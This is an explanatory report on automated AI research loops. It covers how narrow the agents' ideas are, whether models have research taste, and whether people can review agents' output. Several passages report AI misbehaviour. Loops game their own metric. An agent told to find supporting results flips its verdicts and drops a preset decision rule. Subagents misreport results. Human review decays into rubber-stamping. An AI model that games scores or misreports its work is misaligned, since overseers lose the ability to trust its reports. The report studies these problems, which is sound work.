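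Researchers can measure the variety of a set of ideas by sorting them into families and calculating the Shannon entropy of the mix. A family containing a share p of the ideas contributes −p × log₂ p bits, and the entropy is the sum over all families. It is zero when every idea belongs to the same family. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common families that would have the same entropy.

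| Share of ideas in each family | Entropy (bits) | Equivalent number of equal families |
|---|---|---|
| 98%, 2% | 0.14 | 1.1 |
| 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 2 |
| 80%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 1.12 | 2.2 |
| 20% in each of five | 2.32 | 5 |

The result depends on how someone groups the ideas into families. Researchers can avoid grouping ideas by using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then average the cosine distance between pairs of ideas, which is zero when two lists point in the same direction and grows as the directions diverge. But embeddings may also reflect similarities in writing style.

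### A favourite method for each problem

In the August study of ten alignment failures, agents proposed 1,601 methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found that in most searches the agents clearly favoured one family of methods. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on non-sycophantic answers it had generated itself. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. If the remaining methods in each search all belonged to one other family, the effective number of equally common families was 1.1 for sycophancy and 1.2 for power seeking.

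The favourites came from the dominant published work on each failure, which all the agents in a run had read about in the same survey. They differed between failures, so methods varied more across the whole study than within the work on a single failure. Supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers) was the main technique in 56% of all methods, preference optimisation in 28% and self-distillation in 14%. This is as varied as an even split among about 2.8 families. The agents also switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation around the middle of the run on jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, once preference optimisation scored better.

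The methods also varied more than the 98% figure suggests. In the main sycophancy run, 74% of them used activation steering, which pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, often to produce better answers for the model to learn from. Sorting the methods by whether they used steering gives an entropy of 0.83 bits, equivalent to 1.8 equally common families instead of 1.1.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner report that breadth didn't predict performance. Averaged over the ten runs, entropy stayed near half its maximum and drifted down slightly, while the best score kept rising. But a best-so-far score can never fall, so it would rise whether or not breadth mattered. The score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of a run, which they call the productive, exploratory phase. That reading seems doubtful too, because entropy was about as high in the later quarters, and most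 searches find the easy gains first.

*FML-bench* (2025), a benchmark for machine-learning agents, gives mixed evidence on whether exploring more widely improves results. Among agents using the same language model, those that explored more widely tended to do better. The pattern was not reliable when different models were used with the same agent design, since models also differ in reasoning and coding ability. Agent designs also differ in more than breadth of exploration, so the benchmark doesn't establish that exploring more caused the better results.

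### Why narrowing pays at first

An automated research loop can often score better in the short term by repeating what has worked. *Beneath the Diff* (2026), a study of loops that edit code, describes how a loop keeps using a shrinking set of edits because they reliably improve its own metric, even when the underlying system is no better. An unfamiliar method often starts with bugs and poor settings, so its first few scores may be bad even if it could eventually do better.

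Suppose a loop can test 150 methods, and refining a familiar approach will gain 10 points in total, 8 of them in the first quarter of the run. The remaining 112 tests will then add only 2 points. If the loop spends them on an unfamiliar approach instead, it has a 10% chance of gaining 30 points and otherwise gains nothing. Exploring therefore gains 3 points on average, compared with 2 for refining, but nine runs out of ten finish 2 points lower than if the loop had kept refining. There is a 59% chance that five such runs all find nothing, and a company that saw that result would probably stop exploring.

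Sharing results creates a similar tension between better scores and a wider range of ideas. In the sycophancy experiments, five agents that could read one another's results closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 17.1% for five that couldn't. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs differed by more than these two figures do, so the benefit isn't certain. If it is real, a team has an incentive to share every result immediately, which also encourages every agent to build on the best result so far.

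### Conversations with nothing new in them

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a language model talk only to one another for 1,000 rounds, with no topic, task or reward. They ran this three times with each of five models and used embeddings to compare ten-round blocks of text.

The models kept introducing new words, but their conversations stayed close in meaning to where they began. The average cosine distance between the last 500 rounds and the first ten was 0.192. In a separate comparison, human Reddit discussions matched for topic and length ranged further than the models' conversations, by 0.140 on the same scale.

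Nobody retrained these models, so this differs from the model collapse that comes from training on generated data. Kong and colleagues suggest that themes already common in a conversation become more likely to be repeated, while rare ones drop out. In a small Llama model, they found that components that retrieve and repeat earlier text became more active as the conversation went on. A single model talking to itself levelled off in much the same way.

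"Collapse" may be too strong for this. The researchers also measured the range of meanings within equal amounts of text, on a scale normalised for sample size. This range fell by only 0.020 from early to late in the models' conversations, while human discussions scored 0.313 higher than the models'. The two comparisons divided the text differently, but they suggest that the models' conversations were narrow from the start and narrowed only slightly. Different models also ended up discussing partly different things.

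Kong and colleagues tried thirteen kinds of remedy, and none reliably produced broader conversations that still made sense. One was to raise the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Raising it from 0 to 2 made the vocabulary of Microsoft's Phi-4 about 36 times as large, but the distance its conversations moved in meaning fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Most conditions had only three runs per model, so the experiments could have missed a moderate benefit.

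Agents in a research loop get experimental results as well as conversation. A bad score can push them away from a favourite method, as apparently happened in the work on jailbreaks. The conversation experiments are therefore more relevant to agents that discuss what to try before running any experiments.

### Different laboratories, similar ideas

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, tested the brainstorming stage. They gave agents sets of five related papers, asked for a new research idea, and collected 219,655 ideas across 155 research areas. They used five language models and five set-ups, ranging from a single prompt to a tournament in which agents rank and revise competing hypotheses. In every set-up, they explicitly asked for novelty.

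The agents' ideas were about 7.5% less spread out than human papers, with an average distance between two ideas in the same area of 0.554, compared with 0.599 for the papers. This pattern appeared in all of the 12 fields except mathematics. The agents' ideas were also closer to the five starting papers (a distance of 0.322) than were later human papers that cited at least one of them (0.410). That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a paper can cite another in passing while working on something else. Some of the gap in spread could also come from models describing different ideas in similar language.

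Using different models closed only about two fifths of the gap to human papers. Two ideas from different models were 0.570 apart on average, compared with about 0.55 for two ideas from the same model, averaged across the five models. GPT-5.4, the only leading commercial model in the test, produced the most concentrated ideas, at 0.518. Kong and colleagues likewise found no sign that the problem shrinks as models become more capable.

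This overlap could matter when many laboratories use similar agents. Suppose a problem has five possible approaches and only one works. If ten laboratories each pick one at random, the chance that all ten miss the right one is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Now suppose each laboratory follows the recommendation of a model that suggests one approach 80% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. If the right approach is one of the four the model rarely suggests, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

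With 100 independent attempts, that chance falls to 0.6%. Running many cheap agents could therefore make up for a skewed preference, as long as the model sometimes suggests the right approach. But the attempts have to be independent, and they aren't if agents copy the leader of a shared leaderboard.

Effects on a whole field are harder to measure because people decide which suggestions to follow. In a pilot experiment reported in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku to suggest a research direction for each of 24 AI researchers, based on their biographies and paper titles. Four of the 24 received near-duplicates, all about measuring uncertainty in clinical image analysis. The suggestions still included 22 distinct ideas, but the overlap could grow in a larger community.

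Tang and Yang also compared the agents' ideas with what each field studied the following year. The ideas covered 28.5% of the most frequent keywords, while human follow-on papers covered 36.5%. They count this against the agents, but ideas score higher on this measure when they match topics that are about to become popular. Missing some of those topics isn't obviously bad if the worry is that everyone will crowd into the same ones. A more informative study would follow fields that adopt research agents at different times and check whether the range of published work shrinks after each adopts them.

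### Where agents vary as much as people

The best counter-evidence comes from social science. In an earlier project, 73 research teams analysed the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each, and compared the agents with 20 of the human teams.

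By the study's measures, Codex's methods were as varied as the human teams'. Claude Code tried an average of 53 statistical models per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a human team. None of the agents' models exactly matched a human team's, but the estimates were broadly similar.

Running many analyses doesn't guarantee variety, since 50 regressions can differ only in small details. Codex fitted ordinary linear regressions in 95% of its runs and never used logistic regression, a common alternative for yes-or-no outcomes. When the agents combined several survey questions into one measure of support for social policy, both agents' results differed from the human teams' in the same direction, perhaps because the agents chose a more uniform set of questions.

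Variety can also make it easier to reach a conclusion chosen in advance. When the researchers told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, its estimates barely changed, but the share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. With dozens of estimates to choose from, an agent can usually find some that fit. A rule set beforehand for turning estimates into a verdict would prevent this if the agent followed it, but Claude Code mostly left the rule out.

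These results are compatible with Tang and Yang's, because here people had already chosen the question and supplied the data. Agents may analyse a given question in many ways and still propose similar questions. For a company's research loop, varied questions probably matter more than varied analyses, since a team can rerun an analysis later but may never take up a question that nobody proposed.

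### Which remedies help?

Using several models seems to widen the range of ideas if the models work separately. In Tang and Yang's study, two ideas from different models differed slightly more, on average, than two from the same model. But when Kong and colleagues put different models into one conversation, they found no reliable gain. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out that a proposal written by a group of agents comes from their shared conversation, so it isn't an independent sample. A team could therefore have each model write its proposals before it sees the others'.

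An automated research loop can keep an archive of the best method of each kind, even when all the top scores belong to one kind. This preserves starting points that a single leaderboard would discard, but continuing to develop them takes computing time. Xu and colleagues tested a related rule for choosing research suggestions. It takes each suggestion's estimated fit with a researcher and subtracts a penalty for its similarity to the closest suggestion already chosen. For example, if the penalty is a tenth of the similarity, a suggestion with a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.71. Another with a fit of 0.78 and a similarity of 0.4 scores 0.74, so the rule chooses the second, which is less repetitive.

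For 95 AI researchers, the rule made suggestions more varied with very little loss of fit. The average similarity between a suggestion and its nearest neighbour fell from 0.663 to 0.608, and the suggestions kept 99.9% of their fit. However, a language model estimated the fit, and the experiment didn't test the suggested methods. The loss could be larger in a loop that has to train and test every method.

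**Novelty filters.** Chen, Wen and Kirchner reran two of their searches, one on sycophancy and one on power seeking, with a language model that searched the web and approved only methods it rated above 60 out of 100 for surprise. The winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. On the benchmarks, the new sycophancy method did better than the old one, and the new power-seeking method did about equally well. In conversational audits, the new power-seeking method was much safer than the old one, but the new sycophancy method was worse and barely improved on the untrained model.

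The filter pushed the agents beyond their usual methods, but two searches are too few to show whether it helps on average. It also compares each method only with the literature, not with the agents' other proposals, so it could approve twenty versions of one surprising idea. A team worried about narrowing should have the filter compare each method with both.

The two Anthropic studies disagree about human-seeded directions. In the weak-to-strong study, Wen and colleagues sorted ideas into eleven families and compared two teams of nine agents. The agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few families, such as self-training. The agents that were each assigned a different direction stayed spread out, improved faster and finished with a higher score.

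In the August study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried something similar on jailbreaks, with seven runs for each kind of team. Teams that started from five different human ideas began with 1.9 bits of entropy, equivalent to 3.7 equally common families, compared with 1.5 bits (2.8 families) for teams that shared one idea. This advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half, both kinds of team, and a third kind that started with no human idea, were near 0.4 bits (1.3 families). The extra variety at the start didn't improve the final score.

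The August comparison included more runs, but it doesn't refute the earlier one. Wen and colleagues assigned research directions, while the August agents each received one detailed method and could abandon it after a fair try. Agents may need to keep to a direction for longer than that before it makes a difference. Researchers could test this by requiring each agent to stay within its direction for half the run, then letting the agents share their results.

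People may add more variety by choosing problems than by suggesting solutions. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) measured this with product ideas. Ideas scored 0.739 for diversity when a model invented new solutions to problems that students had identified, and 0.575 when it repeatedly rewrote ideas to make them bolder. People working without AI produced the most diverse ideas. Product ideas are easier to invent than research projects, so the size of the effect may be different in research.

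**Training for variety.** Developers can also reward a model for a wider range of ideas. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) used reinforcement learning on a model with 8 billion parameters. The variety of research styles in the model's proposals rose from the equivalent of about 5.2 equally common styles to 6.6, out of a possible seven, but the variety of contribution types rose much less. When Kong and colleagues trained a small model to produce more diverse conversations, its runs became less alike only because each one repeated a different string of nonsense.

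A measure of variety is therefore as easy to game as any other score, and a loop that optimises it still needs a check on quality. That check can't rely only on current benchmark results, since a promising new line of work may score badly for some time. Someone has to decide which low-scoring lines deserve more experiments and when to give up on them.

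## Can AI judge which research is worth doing?

Deciding which low-scoring ideas deserve more experiments takes research taste, the ability to tell which questions and approaches are worth pursuing before the results are in. Taste involves at least three skills: judging proposals, coming up with questions, and noticing when a question is no longer worth answering.

Chen and colleagues argue in their survey that only judging a given proposal resembles ordinary scoring. A judge can mark a proposal, and someone can later compare the mark with expert opinion or the experiment's result. But if nobody thinks of a question, there is nothing to mark, and no log records the omission. Abandoning a project is also hard to score, because the right decision depends on what the team would have done instead.

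### Judging a proposal

Models tend to approve flawed proposals. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, removed the results from 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, to turn them back into proposals. They called a proposal sound if the conference's reviewers had rated the paper high for soundness, and unsound if they had rated it low. Twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 but none from the latest generation, then judged whether each planned experiment could properly test its hypothesis. On average they approved 92% of the sound proposals, but also 74% of the unsound ones. When told to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, they approved 20% of the unsound proposals, but only 36% of the sound ones.

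Neither the lenient nor the strict models filter proposals well. In a batch of 100 proposals with 20 sound ones, the lenient models would approve about 78, of which 76% would be unsound, hardly better than the 80% in the original batch. The strict models would approve about 23, of which 69% would be unsound, and would reject 13 of the 20 sound proposals.

The conference reviewers had read the full papers, so good results may have influenced their marks. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 researchers judge 327 of the proposals without the results. The published percentages are detailed enough to work out how these researchers compare with the models, using the reviewers' marks as the standard:

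| Judge | Unsound proposals approved (%) | Sound proposals approved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average model, standard instructions | 65 | 84 |
| Average model, strict instructions | 16 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4, standard instructions | 27 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict instructions | 19 | 41 |
| Researchers (calculated) | 8 | 58 |

The researchers rejected about two in five of the sound proposals, so people find this hard too. But every model that approved as many sound proposals as they did also approved at least 40% of the unsound ones. The models notice glaring errors but seem to miss subtler flaws. When Ho and colleagues gave 100 sound proposals experiments that badly mismatched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

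An experiment can be sound and still not be worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models did no better than chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction. Reversing the order of the two proposals also changed some models' stated confidence by up to 25 percentage points.

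### Familiar problems, different approaches

One can test a model's choice of research questions by checking whether agents anticipate what people go on to study, since there is no list of correct questions to test against. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI research, collected more than 90,000 proposals from six models, and measured how much of the content of 2026 papers also appeared in the proposals. Because human researchers' ideas also differ, the study compared this overlap with the overlap among the 2026 papers themselves. The agents reached only 18% of that level.

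The agents did find many of the same topics as the human papers. In one area, Zhong and colleagues assigned agents topics and let them see one another's proposals. These agents covered most of the tasks and most of the methods in the human papers, but only about half of the combinations of task and method. Often an agent chose a problem that people were working on and proposed a different solution. For example, some language models use only a few of their components, called experts, for each word, and fetching experts from storage slows them down. One human paper's solution was to retrain the model to reuse the experts it had just used. One agent proposed leaving the model unchanged and predicting which experts it would need next.

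*TastyBench*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares strategic taste to picking a mountain and tactical taste to choosing how to climb it. Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents mainly lack tactical taste, but the evidence is mixed. Approaches are more specific than problems, so they overlap less often among people too. Of the human papers, 4% to 7% matched another on approach, compared with 19% to 28% on the problem. Of the two models for which Zhong and colleagues broke down the results this way, DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell further behind the human level on approaches than on problems, but Llama 4 Scout was about equally far behind on both.

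Matching what people do next is also a doubtful measure of taste. Of the six models, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but human reviewers rated its proposals lowest. An agent could also score badly by having a good idea that nobody else had thought of. To check this, Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers rate 192 documents without telling them which were human papers. Reviewers rated the expected success of the human papers at 71 out of 100 and of the proposals at 50. Proposals that no human paper matched scored 47, compared with 54 for those with a match, so most of the unmatched proposals were probably not overlooked opportunities. However, reviewers guessed that 86% of the proposals came from AI, which may have affected their ratings. Nobody ran the proposed experiments, and none of the six was a leading model.

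### Two unpublished research questions

In a real project, agents also have to respond to disappointing results. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* with what they call shadow evaluations. An agent gets the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade its answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

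Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference. The research question for one was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. For the other, it was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles its training data. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped to set the budgets. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, separate computing credit, and full web access. It could also send drafts to several AI reviewers.

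The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas, which fits *IdeaTaste*'s finding that agents can reach the same topics as people.

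But both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration. It settled on a method after five hours, when a quick test gave some positive results, and never tried its other two methods. The agent working on tables considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours, mostly with small or artificial datasets. It then spent the remaining days arguing that no such detector could exist. One grader, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

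The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended accepting a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders made later. The agents responded by adding caveats, narrowing their claims and fixing minor points. Neither started over, although both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Both also gave too much weight to a more lenient external AI reviewer, which recommended accepting early drafts.

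Kirgis and colleagues repeated the work on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness. This agent found a real dataset, an improvement, but again its experiments were too small and it contributed nothing new. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, so it had little left to test the best one properly.

Two papers are a very small sample. If agents could write an acceptable paper 30% of the time, the median guess of the colleagues surveyed beforehand, they would still fail twice in a row about half the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, two failures can't rule out a success rate as high as 77%. How the agents failed is therefore more informative than the number of failures, especially since a second model made similar mistakes.

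The design may also have counted against the agents. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, had their own answers to the same questions, and were co-authors of the study. No human team tried to answer either question in six days. The agents had to submit a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing, which may have encouraged the negative result on tables. A software bug forced the agents to restart from their notes, 14 times in one run and five in the other. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. They couldn't test Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research.

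### An honest loop with an outdated question

The agents in the shadow evaluations were mostly honest, but honest measurement is not enough if the research loop is working on the wrong problem. The agents started with marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Assistants working under the main agent misreported results five times, and the main agent caught it each time.

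Chen and colleagues call this problem "frame lock-in". For example, the agent from the start of this report, which improves a small model's school mathematics, might raise the model's accuracy on arithmetic from 90% to 95%. It might do this with an answer key it can't edit, new questions for every test and a wide range of methods. But if the company meanwhile gives the model a calculator that gets nearly all of the same sums right, users no longer benefit from the improvement, even though it is real and the loop's records show steady progress.

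Nothing inside the mathematics loop measures whether arithmetic still matters. A loop could monitor other failures. If a model games its score, a held-out test may reveal a gap, and if ideas become repetitive, a measure of diversity will fall. Amazon's loop for logic puzzles could correct its course because people had given it a second score and instructed it to use that one. To learn whether arithmetic still matters, someone would have to look outside the mathematics loop, at what users now do with the model.

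Giving agents a good memory may make this worse. Chen and colleagues cite work in which records of past failures helped agents progress faster but could also keep a capable agent from trying anything outside the earlier plan. They also cite the McNamara fallacy, the habit of focusing on what is easy to measure at the expense of what is important. People commit it too, and a research team with a successful benchmark and a grant to renew has reasons to continue the same line of work.

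### Keeping a scientist on the selection path

At the travel company Trip.com, a person helped choose the direction of an automated research loop. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (Wu and Hsieh, 2026) describes how agents improved the model that ranks accommodation in the company's search results. Three language models voted on which idea to try next and whether to keep each change. A human scientist set the goals, settled the models' disagreements about direction, and sometimes redirected the work on intuition. The scientist didn't approve every step, because one overall score determined whether a change had helped.

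The score measures how well the model ranks things users go on to click or book above things they don't. A human-designed model had raised it by 0.118 percentage points in about a month. The loop then added 0.083 points in about a week, using roughly eleven times as much computing. Its best ideas were standard in language and image processing, but the company's ranking team hadn't used them.

Wu and Hsieh still consider human taste important. They warn that their loop may favour ideas that raise the score quickly over ones whose benefits would come later, and that some apparent improvements came from bugs, such as an accidental increase in the model's size. But they report only single runs and no comparison with a loop that had no scientist, so we can't tell how much the scientist's judgement contributed. The scientist also suggested where to look by telling the agents that earlier gains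 probably came from making one part of the model larger.

### Is human taste any better?

People may be a poor standard for taste. When NeurIPS organisers had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. In *TASTE*, researchers who rated proposals independently agreed on 53% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Agreement rose to 68% after Baig and colleagues let them discuss the proposals in pairs and counted only strongly held judgements. The 77% figure also excludes pairs with similar scores, so it describes how people do on easier comparisons. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either they or the models had enough time and information to form a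 considered opinion.

Taste may also be something models can learn from results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains models on pairs of ideas with known benchmark scores, so that they can predict which of two new ideas will do better. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that models can beat experts at this. Models trained on past outcomes have produced the best predictions for research ideas so far, according to Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*

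The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* describes a test that compared models with people directly. A Claude model saw the record of a project up to a point where the researcher took a detour, and proposed the next step. Another Claude, which knew how the project had turned out, preferred the model's step in 50% of cases for Opus 4.7 and 60% for Mythos. The test favours the models because it begins where people went astray, and it gives little evidence about the many times when the researcher chose well.

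Training on outcomes is also better suited to teaching AI to choose approaches than to choose questions. Researchers can find out within hours or days which of two methods scores higher on a benchmark, but it may take years to learn whether higher scores on that benchmark were worth pursuing. Citations arrive sooner, but they partly reflect how fashionable a topic is.

Quick experiments could make research taste less necessary. At Trip.com, two of the loop's early designs scored below the human one, and a team that had to wait longer for each result might have given up on them. The agents had time to test whether the training settings were at fault, and lowering one setting raised the second design's gain from 0.068 to 0.159 points, compared with 0.118 for the human design. In Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures, where each method took about 30 minutes to train, human starting ideas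 made no clear difference.

One can estimate how many experiments good judgement saves. Bansal and colleagues, most of them at the company Autolab AI, had models predict the effects of 269 changes to machine-learning programs. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82% of the time about whether a change would help or hurt, and its predictions shared about half of their variation with the real results (R² = 0.49). If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the idea such a model ranks highest should, on average, beat the average idea by 70% (√0.49) as much as the best idea does. Picking one idea out of 100 this way is about as good as testing 16 ideas chosen at random and keeping the best, assuming the experiments measure quality perfectly.

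That saves just over an hour when an experiment takes five minutes, but 15 weeks of computing when it takes a week on a large cluster. Taste therefore matters most for large training runs that are too expensive to repeat. The estimate may be generous, because the researchers had asked for half of the changes to make the program worse. In a real research loop, all the ideas are meant to help, so they are probably harder to tell apart. Accuracy also varied a lot by task. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one and 0.02 on another.

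### What would show that the gap has closed?

To show that it can judge proposals, a model would have to assess new, unpublished ones as well as experienced researchers do, approving no more unsound proposals and rejecting no more sound ones. This is the easiest test to run, and a model could pass it soon. Fable 5 already agreed with researchers on 69% of the *TASTE* pairs whose two proposals answered different prompts.

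To test whether agents can come up with good questions, researchers could collect proposals from agents and from people, choose some of each at random, and carry out each one with the same budget. Reviewers who didn't know the source would then judge the results, and ideally judge them again a few years later. A larger set of shadow evaluations would show whether agents can choose good approaches, provided that human teams got the same question and the same six days. If people succeeded 60% of the time and agents 30%, a study would need about 42 projects from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kirgis and colleagues plan to study more papers, but each one takes days of an expert's time.

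The ability to abandon a question needs its own test. Researchers could give a loop a worthwhile objective and then make it obsolete partway through, for example by releasing a free tool that solves the problem. The agents would be able to find the news, but their instructions and scoring would stay the same. To pass, the loop would have to stop and explain why. It would also have to continue in control runs where the new tool doesn't really solve the problem, because otherwise an agent that quits at any bad news would pass.

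## Can people review what the loops produce?

Even when a loop works on a worthwhile question, someone has to check its answers. In most of the work that Chen and colleagues surveyed, an automatic score determines which changes the loop keeps, and people audit the outcome. The audit gives little protection if people have time to read only a small part of what the agents produce, or if they approve work they haven't understood.

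### How much can one person check?

In Anthropic's August study of ten alignment failures, agents proposed 1,601 methods. A reviewer who spent half an hour on each would need 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, not counting the chips that train the models, and they paid human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working on one failure for 48 hours would cost about $960, while reviewing the roughly 150 methods they propose would cost about $11,000.

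Suppose 1% of the methods, or 16, are seriously flawed, and one reviewer has a week. In that time the reviewer can examine 80 methods, or 5%. If the reviewer picks them at random, the chance of examining none of the flawed ones is 0.95^16, or 44%. If the reviewer also overlooks half the flaws in the methods they examine, the chance of finding no flaws rises to 67%.

A warning sign that identifies riskier methods can help a lot. Suppose an automatic monitor flags 160 methods, including 8 of the 16 flawed ones. The table shows the chance that the reviewer examines no flawed method in a week, both in this case and if the monitor flags none of the 16 flawed ones.

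| How the reviewer uses 80 reviews | Monitor flags 8 of the 16 (%) | Monitor flags none of the 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 44 | 44 |
| All on flagged methods | 0.4 | 100 |
| 60 on flagged methods, 20 on others | 2 | 80 |

Reviewing only flagged methods works best if the monitor is good, but it can never reveal a kind of flaw that the monitor doesn't detect. Keeping 20 reviews for unflagged methods makes review only slightly less effective when the monitor works. When the monitor misses a kind of flaw, the reviewer will probably miss it too in any one week, but the chance of missing it ten weeks in a row is only about 11%.

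It also makes sense for reviewers to spend more time on methods that someone will use. The study reported ten methods as its results, and one reviewer could spend a full day on each in two weeks. The losing methods still need some checking, because later agents may build on them.

### When a company doubled its output

The best field evidence comes from ordinary software development, where colleagues routinely review each other's changes. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a company that sells customer-support software told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at that company from January 2024 to April 2026.

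The average active developer's pull requests rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The number of active developers also grew, so the company's total rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The typical pull request was also nearly twice as long.

AI reviewers took on much of the extra work. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a human reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%, and the share that people approved without commenting stayed at about half.

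People reviewed more pull requests in April 2026 than in early 2025, but a smaller share of the total. For every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025, it had about 310 in April 2026. The number with a written human comment therefore rose from about 39 to 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

People don't seem to have reviewed AI-written code less than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those the company had labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review, and received about 9% more comments. But by the end of the study period, about 90% of pull requests had the label, which left few others for comparison.

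The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change did not rise, and developers didn't make an unusual number of bug fixes after AI-written changes. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence that the missing reviews were unnecessary, because people revert a change only if they notice a fault. Suppose 2% of changes have a serious fault and people notice half of these, so they revert 1% of all changes. If thinner review raises the fault rate to 4%, and developers who know the code less well notice only a quarter of the faults, they still revert 1%.

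He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures miss undetected defects and code that becomes harder to maintain. Bug fixes per developer also rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, and they can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new. A research loop may get even less warning than this company did, because customers complain when software breaks, but a false research result may have no visible effect beyond misleading the next experiment.

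AI laboratories also have far too few people for the amount of work they need to check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. At that ratio, a researcher who spent half of each workday checking agents' work would have less than ten minutes to check each hour of it.

OpenAI also found that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to produce this figure, which covers six months and leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It suggests that agents still depend on people for longer tasks, and that people follow the work closely enough to correct it. OpenAI doesn't report what the interventions were, so some may have corrected a bad assumption while others just supplied a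 missing file. Researchers will have less reason to follow what agents do as the agents need less help.

### How review becomes a formality

Human reviewers mostly see the flaws that are hardest to spot, because the loop has already discarded work that failed its tests. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes made a mistake that caused a check to fail, and sometimes made a mistake that passed the checks. Participants readily caught the mistakes that failed a check, but they often missed the ones that passed while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't reveal the mistake, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

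Fluent output makes such flaws easier to miss. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers make similar mistakes when they assume that an agent will follow its plan exactly, or that code is correct because it passed its tests. Most of this evidence comes from outside AI research, but research agents also produce fluent papers, long reference lists and code that passes its tests.

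Approval can also become a habit, which is hard to break because approving is nearly always the right decision. In the earlier example, someone who approved all 1,601 methods unread would be right 99% of the time. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI about how this happens. One checked the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another became careful again only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when agents produce more than people can review, and warns that this can begin long before any failure gets through.

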